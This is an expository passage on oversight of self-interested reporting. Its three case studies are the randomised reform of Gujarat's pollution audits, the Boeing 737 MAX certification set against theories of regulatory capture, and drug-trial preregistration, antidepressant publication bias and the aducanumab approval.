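The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 plants at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant could not dismiss the auditor to get a better report or a lower price. The auditor's fee came from a central pool of money raised for the study and was the same whatever the auditor reported. The researchers set it at 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.

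The researchers also introduced *back-checks*, in which someone else repeats a random sample of an auditor's measurements without warning. Staff from engineering colleges visited the plant, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, but not which ones the colleges would pick. The colleges did not compete with the auditors for audit work, because the rules assigned them to a different class of plants.

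In the second year, the researchers added pay for accuracy. They ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the total cost.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules, to find out how honest the auditors there were. They did not warn the auditors, and the readings did not affect anyone's pay or go to the board.

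### What the back-checks found

The clearest evidence concerns particulate matter, the dust and soot from a boiler's chimney. Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

The back-checks did not show the cluster of readings just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have shown it if the cluster had an innocent explanation, such as plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires, or officials setting the limit at a level that most plants already met. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had apparently made clean plants look dirtier than they were. We would expect this if they were writing down a safe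 number without measuring anything, and moral seduction is a poor explanation for that.

Across all eight pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80%. The paper's estimates also allow a rough calculation of how informative the audits were.

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
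| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| False approval rate | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | 1.5 | 7.1 |

Under the old rules, an auditor's approval should have raised the board's confidence that a reading was within the limit only from 56% to 66%. Under the new rules, approval should have raised that confidence from 62% to 92%. These figures assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit. Some must have done so, because pollution varies from day to day, so approval was somewhat weaker evidence under both sets of rules than the figures imply. It was still much stronger evidence under the new rules than under the old ones.

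The new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors working under them still reported 39% of plants in the narrow band below the limit for particulate matter, but back-checks found only 14% there.

### The same firms, reporting differently

The researchers assigned plants to the two groups at random, so the groups were alike, but their auditors may have differed. Audit firms volunteered to work under the new rules, and the more honest firms may have been more willing to volunteer.

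Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. If the new rules had worked only by attracting better firms, each of these firms would have reported in the same way for both groups of plants. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the choice of firms explains none of the effect.

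This comparison is also evidence against the idea that auditors became more honest because they were better off, since an audit firm would have had the extra money at every plant it visited. A firm might have sent its most careful team to the plants with back-checks, but that would itself be a response to the new rules.

Duflo and colleagues also compared each firm's readings with the back-checks, which allows for any real difference in pollution between the plants. The new rules still appeared to reduce under-reporting, but this result is less conclusive. The sample was much smaller, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the rules had no effect.

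Gujarat had tried to secure honest audits by certifying auditors. The experiment suggests that audit firms in the state could already measure pollution properly, and that they did so more often when they had an incentive to.

### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

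The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, far above the limit. The board's penalties explain why. When its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A very dirty plant therefore risked much more from an honest report than a plant slightly over the limit did.

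The average fall also depends heavily on a few plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

More frequent inspection had a less certain effect. In a parallel trial, retired board staff doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Early results appear in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the organisation that funded the work. The plants received more citations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The researchers suggest that an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty. The two estimates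 are too imprecise to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do, but they suggest that extra scrutiny has little effect on a plant that does not expect to be penalised for what is found.

### Which part of the package did the work

The researchers tested the new rules as one package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. They reason that an auditor who gets a generous flat fee but is never checked can skip the measurements, keep the fee and take a bribe as well. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because lenient ones will still win business. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the laboratory work.

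The experiment also provides some evidence on paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, as the plants cleaned up. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers take this as a sign that the bonus made auditors more accurate. But they introduced the bonus for every auditor under the new rules at the same time, so no comparison group had back-checks without a bonus. They had also shown auditors their first-year accuracy scores and reassigned them to plants, and either change could have contributed to the jump.

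The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker still. Late in the second year, audit firms that had recently received a back-check at one plant under the old rules began to report more accurately at other plants under those rules. Duflo and colleagues call this finding tentative. It suggests that firms changed their behaviour once they realised that someone might check those plants too.

The experiment also had favourable conditions. Another team could repeat a measurement within days, using the same equipment and without understanding the plant's business. Company accounts are harder to re-examine, and a new auditor needs time to learn them, so the researchers suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. An AI system's work would probably also be harder to back-check than a pollution measurement. The board was willing to punish the worst offenders, and had cut off the utilities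 of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Two years may also be too short to show how people would adapt. The colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission and did not put them into effect until 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the plant nor the board can choose them, and plants pay a fixed amount for the audit.

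By 2019, Gujarat had dropped the back-checks. 3ie found that officials were reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. No official explained why, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have used their influence. Gujarat thus removed the plant's power over the auditor without creating a way to catch an auditor who invents a reading. The 80% reduction in false reports came from the stricter system tested in the experiment, so the experiment cannot show how much of that reduction Gujarat kept. A new round of back-checks at a few hundred plants could measure it.

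Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model and consulted widely but changed nothing. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform, and companies could have challenged new rules in court.

In a later trial in Surat, plants had devices that automatically sent live readings of their particulate emissions to the regulator, and researchers randomly chose half of the plants to trade permits to pollute. J-PAL reports that these plants cut their emissions by 20% to 30% relative to the rest. Because both groups had the devices, the trial tested the effect of permit trading, not of more honest measurement as in the audit experiment.

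Random assignment became national policy in August 2025, when India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules. The rules require it for audits of projects covered by environmental law and bar auditors from examining work that they or their firms helped to prepare. But they leave the size of the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits assigned by the project's owner. The agency in charge has a general duty to monitor auditors' performance, which could include back-checks if it chose to pay for them. Law and Other Things' legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

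The government did not appoint that agency until March 2026, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. It chose the council, a government body, for a five-year term. In a notice dated May 26, 2026, the council told would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

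## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Gujarat's pollution board distrusted its auditors but for years let the plants they audited pay them. Economists and lawyers call it *regulatory capture* when regulators end up favouring the firms they regulate. American aircraft certification is a hard case, because the manufacturer employs many of the people who approve its designs on the government's behalf.

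### Theories of regulatory capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. An industry can use the government's coercive power to win subsidies, shut out competitors, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business and had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. Voters cannot decide each measure separately, so they leave these decisions to representatives, whom an industry with a large stake can influence.

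Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea is now closely tied to his name. He probably overstated it, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five main weaknesses of his article. His theory also has little to do with what regulators know, since an industry could use its political strength on a regulator that knew everything about it.

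Laffont and Tirole explain how a firm's better information can give it the means to reward the officials who oversee it. Suppose a firm can supply a service for $80 million, but Congress knows only that the cost is either $80 million or $100 million, and sets up an agency to find out. If the agency discovers the true cost and keeps quiet, Congress pays $100 million, and the firm gains an extra $20 million and can afford to reward the officials for their silence, perhaps with jobs later. Congress could remove the temptation by paying only what the firm spends, but then the firm would have little reason to cut costs. They find that the threat of capture pushes governments toward such weak incentives.

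Law professor Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes a form of capture that doesn't require a deal between companies and officials. US law requires an agency that is writing a rule to consider everything people send it, but doesn't require them to keep it short or clear, which Wagner calls "filter failure". Companies respond by sending as much as they can. Agency staff struggle to keep up, and groups with less money drop out, so a company can exhaust its opponents instead of persuading them. According to Wagner, this *information capture* can happen even when officials are determined to resist and no company is trying to manipulate them. One of Wagner's remedies is for judges to defer less to an agency when only one side could afford to take part.

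Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution issued by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They argue that industry has an advantage at three stages:

- **Before the proposal.** The EPA needs companies' data on their industrial processes and does not have to record its meetings with them. One official said of the relationship, "We help them; they help us."
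- **During public comment.** Anyone may comment, but a group that cannot afford to file detailed comments loses the right to challenge the rule in court.
- **After the final rule.** Companies can sue and then negotiate changes in private. In one earlier case, on wood preserving, 267 people and groups commented but only three groups went to court. Two environmental groups stayed out of the lawsuit, which undid some of what they had won.

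Courts seldom correct the result, since they ruled on only about 8% of the 90 rules. But frequent contact with industry does not prove capture, because an agency sensibly relying on experts would also talk mostly to the people who run the factories.

In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss object that scholars too often infer capture from outcomes they dislike. They ask scholars to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately to cause the shift. Wagner's information capture could fail this test because it can occur without intent. Intent matters more for assigning blame than for deciding whether to trust a verdict. But the warning about outcomes applies to the 737 MAX. The two crashes show that the regulator approved an unsafe aircraft,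 which an honest and independent regulator could also have done.

### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each new airliner and then certifies every finished plane as safe to operate. Its Organization Designation Authorization programme lets manufacturers do much of this work. Boeing employees known as *authorized representatives* check on the agency's behalf whether a design meets FAA requirements. Drug regulators also depend on the manufacturer's evidence, but their own staff review it.

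Delegation in some form goes back about a century, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the committee's Democratic staff. FAA employees used to supervise individual company engineers directly, but from 2004 the agency moved toward delegating to whole companies and overseeing their systems. An industry advisory group that the FAA formed in 2012 pressed for more delegation. By 2021 the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted for the agency, or about 60 each.

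### MCAS and the two crashes

The fullest account of the MAX's approval is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote this report too, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million on this contract alone.

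The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the wings met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could force down the nose of a plane that was flying normally, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

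On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people aboard. The same fault had occurred on the plane's previous flight, when an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

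### What Boeing knew and what it told the FAA

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee compared Boeing's internal records with what reached the agency.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared the result |
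| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim | The committee found no evidence that the authorized representative who agreed to the plan told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabilizer at low speeds | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
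| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | The FAA learned of it only after the Lion Air crash |

According to the minutes of the June 2013 meeting, the reason for the plan was that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The timing of the redesign and of Boeing's request to change the manual, in March 2016, looks suspicious, but the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two.

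The simulator test mattered because the FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. Boeing concluded in its analysis that a delay of more than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. The test result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. Yet the rules did not require Boeing to give the result to the FAA.

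Boeing's managers did not have all the relevant information either. The chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the simulator test had gone badly. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. Poor communication between the FAA's own offices made it even harder for anyone at the agency to understand the system as a whole.

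### Three failures with different remedies

**Boeing withheld evidence.** An FAA engineer who saw the simulator result would have had good reason to question the four-second assumption, and perhaps to demand a safer design or more training. The committee also blames the FAA for asking too few questions. But Milgrom and Roberts's work on interested parties implies that a judge can draw conclusions from silence only if it knows what to ask about, and Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to a familiar system. A duty to disclose test results would address this problem directly.

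Boeing employed the authorized representatives who judged its design on the FAA's behalf, and they did not all miss the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, and one raised the problem again after the 2016 test flight. Colleagues, especially test pilots, dismissed the later warning. Moral seduction cannot fully explain why the problem did not reach the FAA, because at least one representative saw it. Fear may have played a part. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But nobody has shown that fear silenced the representatives who saw the problem, and their colleagues may have convinced them that the design was safe.

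An engineer at GE Aviation described the same conflict to the Senate Commerce Committee, saying that he had to prepare a new engine for its tests and also conduct the tests for the FAA. More disclosure will not solve this problem if the people who must disclose depend on the company for their careers. They need protection from retaliation and someone at the FAA they can call.

**The regulator's managers sided with the firm.** In some cases, FAA specialists had the relevant facts but their superiors overruled them. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee cites a dispute over lightning protection on the Boeing 787. A former FAA engineer told the Senate committee that a colleague had warned managers about the 787's lithium-ion battery, which had no fireproof enclosure. The batteries later caught fire, and the FAA grounded the aircraft and required changes that included a steel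 box around the battery. The specialist was right in this case, though specialists can be too cautious and managers must sometimes overrule them.

A draft survey of FAA safety staff suggests a wider problem. 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report them. Neither disclosure by Boeing nor independent representatives would help if managers were unwilling to act on what they learned. Specialists would then need a way to appeal to someone outside the chain of command, or managers would have to publish their reasons for overruling them.

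The months between the crashes show that better information alone can achieve little. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate covered the whole life of the fleet, and officials may have expected the fix to arrive before another accident, so the decision need not have been favouritism. They said they lacked the data to justify grounding the plane.

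The committee calls the outcome regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent is strong, since Boeing's records show employees trying to limit scrutiny and training. The effect on the FAA's decisions is harder to prove. In the clearest case, the agency provisionally agreed in 2016 that pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training, as Boeing had wanted, and estimated that the computer-based course would take about two hours. But even wholly independent FAA managers might have made the same decision about a system the agency misunderstood.

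Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the rules, in which case the rules were part of the problem. Boeing responded to the House report by pointing to a new board safety committee and a reorganisation that had its engineers report to the chief engineer, according to Business Jet Traveler's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures*.

### The case for delegation

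The FAA would struggle to certify an airliner without the manufacturer's engineers. It would have to replace about 1,500 people at Boeing alone and compete with industry for experts in software and automation. New employees would also know less about a design than people who had worked on it for years. The representative who asked about the single sensor could do so because he knew the system well.

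Flying also became very safe under delegation. The Senate Commerce Committee reports that US airline deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. In 2017 scheduled airlines worldwide carried 4.1 billion passengers and had about 50 deaths, or 12.2 per billion passengers. This record counts against the idea that delegation routinely lets dangerous aircraft through. It does not show that delegation caused the improvement, because pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance also affect safety. It is also a weak test of the newer system of delegating to whole companies, because airliners stay in service for decades and most of those flying before 2018 had designs that the FAA had approved under older arrangements.

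Manufacturers also have a strong reason to build safe planes, but their interest in avoiding disaster protects the public only if the people making the decisions understand the risk. The MAX crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, about 50 times the most it could have lost on the Southwest contract. A company that weighed only those two sums would still have avoided simulator training if it put the chance of disaster below about 2%. Managers who did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor could easily have thought the chance was much lower.

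The experiment in Gujarat suggests a compromise. Manufacturers could pay into a central fund, which the FAA would use to hire and pay the engineers who act on its behalf. This would remove Boeing's control over the engineers' careers but keep some of their expertise. It would be harder to run than pollution audits, because an engineer needs years with a design to understand it, and moving engineers between companies would risk exposing trade secrets.

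### The 2020 reform law

Congress kept delegation but tightened the FAA's supervision of it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, gives the FAA the power to approve each authorized representative and requires it to assign them safety advisers from its own staff. The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior, such as how quickly pilots will respond. The act also extends whistleblower protection to employees of manufacturers and their suppliers.

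These provisions address the withheld evidence and the pressure on representatives more directly than they address managers who overrule specialists. To deal with overruling, the act relies mainly on an annual survey of the FAA's safety culture and a voluntary system for reporting concerns. The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the law. It missed a September 2021 deadline to review whether it had enough technical staff, and by November it had not conducted that year's survey.

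Evidence on whether the law has worked is indirect and mostly discouraging. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, described much of it in a 2025 letter to the FAA. An expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's system still left room for retaliation against representatives. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's Inspector General counted 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. That number is hard to interpret because better protection could lead more people to complain even if the pressure had eased.

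The Inspector General's findings on the FAA's own judgment are more troubling. The agency had stopped Boeing from certifying finished MAX aircraft in 2019 and finished 787s in 2022. In August 2023 FAA officials asked their superiors to return this power, citing steady improvement in quality, but the agency's data showed that quality had declined. In January 2024, before senior officials could approve the request, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The request shows that FAA officials could still reach a conclusion that favoured Boeing when their own evidence contradicted it. The blowout does not test the law's limits on delegating design work, because it was a production failure.

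### Boeing's authority in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years instead of the usual five, to see whether the company would improve. It renewed the authorization for another three years from June 2025. The agency had seen improvements in most of the areas it reviewed, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*.

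The FAA returned Boeing's power to certify finished planes in stages. The Inspector General had urged the FAA to set measurable criteria first, and the FAA had agreed to do so by the end of September 2025. That month it let Boeing certify some MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume certifying all MAX and 787 aircraft. It said that findings on production quality over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

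Having the FAA and Boeing's representatives inspect planes in alternating weeks is a better test than trusting Boeing's reports, because both groups examined planes from the same factories. If Boeing's representatives had been lenient, they would probably have found fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors. But the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and the representatives knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. They may become less strict now that the comparison is over. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits. To check for leniency, it could run back-checks, like those in Gujarat, on planes that Boeing has certified.

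This trial covered the certification of finished planes, so it reveals little about whether Boeing's representatives now pass on doubts about a design. The FAA made its latest design decision on October 20, 2026, when it approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the approval triggers new safety requirements across the MAX fleet. Boeing once expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023 and now expects to deliver it in 2027. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) attributes the delay to technical as well as regulatory problems, so a stricter regulator may be only part of the explanation. Records of the concerns that representatives raised during the review, and of how the FAA responded to each, would be better evidence of whether the agency's judgment has become more independent.

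## Drug approval: fixing the test before the results are known

A drug company knows far more about its product than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, because it developed the drug and planned and paid for the trials. Boeing had a similar advantage over the aviation regulator and could keep a bad simulator result to itself. A drug company has less freedom, because the FDA requires a particular kind of test and has its own staff analyse the results.

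### How a drug trial reaches the FDA

*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes the basic standard for approving a drug. A company must show in a well-controlled trial that patients who took the drug did better than a comparison group, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain.

The company first writes a protocol, which sets out who can take part, how long treatment lasts and the *primary outcome*, the measure that decides whether the trial has succeeded. It also enters the trial and its outcome measures in a public registry, a step called *preregistration*. The investigators then assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an older drug, so they cannot give the new drug to the patients most likely to recover anyway. Most large trials are also double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment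 each patient is receiving, so their hopes for the drug affect both groups equally.

Afterwards the company sends the FDA the data on each patient, and the agency's statisticians redo the analysis. They can check, for example, which patients the company counted. Suppose 100 patients start a drug, 30 drop out and 40 of the rest improve. The success rate is 40% if the company counts everyone who started, but 57% if it counts only those who finished. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, published antidepressant trials mostly left out the dropouts, while the analyses that companies had to give regulators included them.

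### Antidepressants in the journals and at the FDA

Companies seeking approval must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, but for years they could choose which ones to publish. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA reports with the published versions for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives their counts.

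| | FDA judged the trial positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 |
| Published as not positive | 0 | 3 |
| Unpublished | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%). The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the FDA's data did. A successful trial had a 97% chance of being published as a success and an unsuccessful one had a 31% chance, so a favourable article had a likelihood ratio of only about 3.2.

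These figures treat the FDA's verdict on each trial as correct. That is reasonable because regulatory review makes an analysis harder to manipulate, as *Effectiveness of antidepressants* notes. The FDA had approved all 12 drugs, and the figures measure how faithfully the journals reported the trials, not whether the drugs work.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals published 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials with results that matched the FDA's, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much as they had the older drugs'. None of the six unpublished trials had a public registry number, which suggests that registration makes a trial's results harder to withhold.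 But the published versions of two registered trials still contradicted the FDA's assessment.

Enforcement has been weak. US law lets the FDA fine companies that fail to post trial results within a year, but *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2021 the agency had issued four notices and collected no fines.

### Heart trials before and after registration

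*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

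In 12 of the 25 later trials, investigators found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If they had been free to choose the main measure after seeing the results, they could have reported success in nearly half the trials, not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the decline. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later trials did not use tougher comparisons. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made good results more likely. A shortage of promising drugs is also unlikely to be the cause, because the FDA had already approved the treatments. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin concede that they cannot show registration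 caused the decline.

Changes in what the trials measured explain little of the decline. Sixteen of the earlier trials on their list, but only four of the later ones, measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve more easily than survival. Yet among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

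The timing is a more serious problem. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year the public registry opened, so many investigators probably registered after their trials had begun. Very large trials also often find no benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but nobody can say how much. The best evidence that it does is the 12 trials with a favourable secondary result.

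### What preregistration removes and what it leaves

Preregistration works by taking away the company's choice of which result to present. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking good on any one measure, and a drug that works has an 80% chance. If the company must name one measure in advance, success is 32 times as likely for a working drug as for a useless one. If it can take ten measures and present the best, the useless drug's chance rises to about 22% (assuming the measures vary independently), so success is at most about 4.5 times as likely for a working drug. Under preregistration, the company knows just as much and may be just as biased, but the regulator does not have to detect the bias.

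The regulator must also know how many trials the company ran. The antidepressant vilazodone succeeded in two trials and failed in five, and only the two successes appeared in journals. A useless drug would succeed in both of two trials about once in 1,600 times, but in at least two of seven about once in 80. The FDA knew of all seven trials when it approved the drug, so it could at least weigh the failures, which doctors relying on the journals could not do.

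A company that preregisters every trial still designs the trials, much like the prosecutor who must report honestly but chooses the investigation. The company can shape the result in three ways.

A new drug looks better when it is tested against a weak or outdated treatment. In *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, Glaus, Herrle and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies had tested new drugs against the treatments that a German health committee considered the right comparison, across 321 uses approved in Europe. Companies had done so for at least some patients in 78% of the approvals from 2011–2012, but in only 39% of those from 2023–2024. Other countries might choose different comparisons, but that would not easily explain the fall.

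A company can measure a *surrogate* outcome, such as tumour size, that stands in for what patients care about. Surrogates give quicker answers but can mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until one of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list found that the drugs caused deaths. Surrogates remain common in cancer medicine. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from the professional society RAPS, reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses that relied on surrogates.

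When choosing patients for a drug study, a company can exclude people who are old or have other illnesses, or run a trial period first and drop those who respond badly. The result may be correct for the people tested but too optimistic for those who will take the drug.

The FDA can object to any of these choices when it reviews a protocol, so the protection depends on how firmly it does so.

### Aducanumab

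Fixing the test in advance also fails if the regulator accepts a different test after seeing the results. This happened with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen started two large trials in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee's analysis indicated that they would probably fail. It then reanalysed the data and argued that the drug worked. One trial now appeared successful, but the other did not.

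*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation into what followed, conducted by staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. They found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. The true number is unknown because the agency kept no complete record. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, although the agency's own statisticians had doubts about the data. FDA staff drafted one paragraph of the document and then asked Biogen to move it into the company's section.

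In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab recommended approving it. An internal FDA council also responded unfavourably in April 2021. The agency then switched to *accelerated approval*, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The surrogate here was amyloid plaque, a protein build-up in the brain, which aducanumab reduced. The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021, without asking its advisers about this route, and three of them resigned in protest.

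The FDA defended its contact with Biogen, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022) that frequent interaction with companies is part of its job. Its internal review called the early contact appropriate, though more extensive than usual. An agency eager for any new Alzheimer's treatment might have made the same decision without Biogen's influence. The FDA even recommended approving the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, though Biogen had tested it only in people in the early stages of the disease and some Biogen staff had reservations. But officials who had spent a year helping a company analyse its data were poorly placed to judge the result, much like auditors reviewing accounts they had already approved.

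Aducanumab sold badly. Several major hospitals refused to offer it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had projected peak sales of up to $18 billion a year but took in $3 million in 2021. In January 2024 it announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. A related drug, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people, which gives some support to targeting plaque, but the FDA did not have that result when it approved aducanumab in 2021.

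### Who pays for the review

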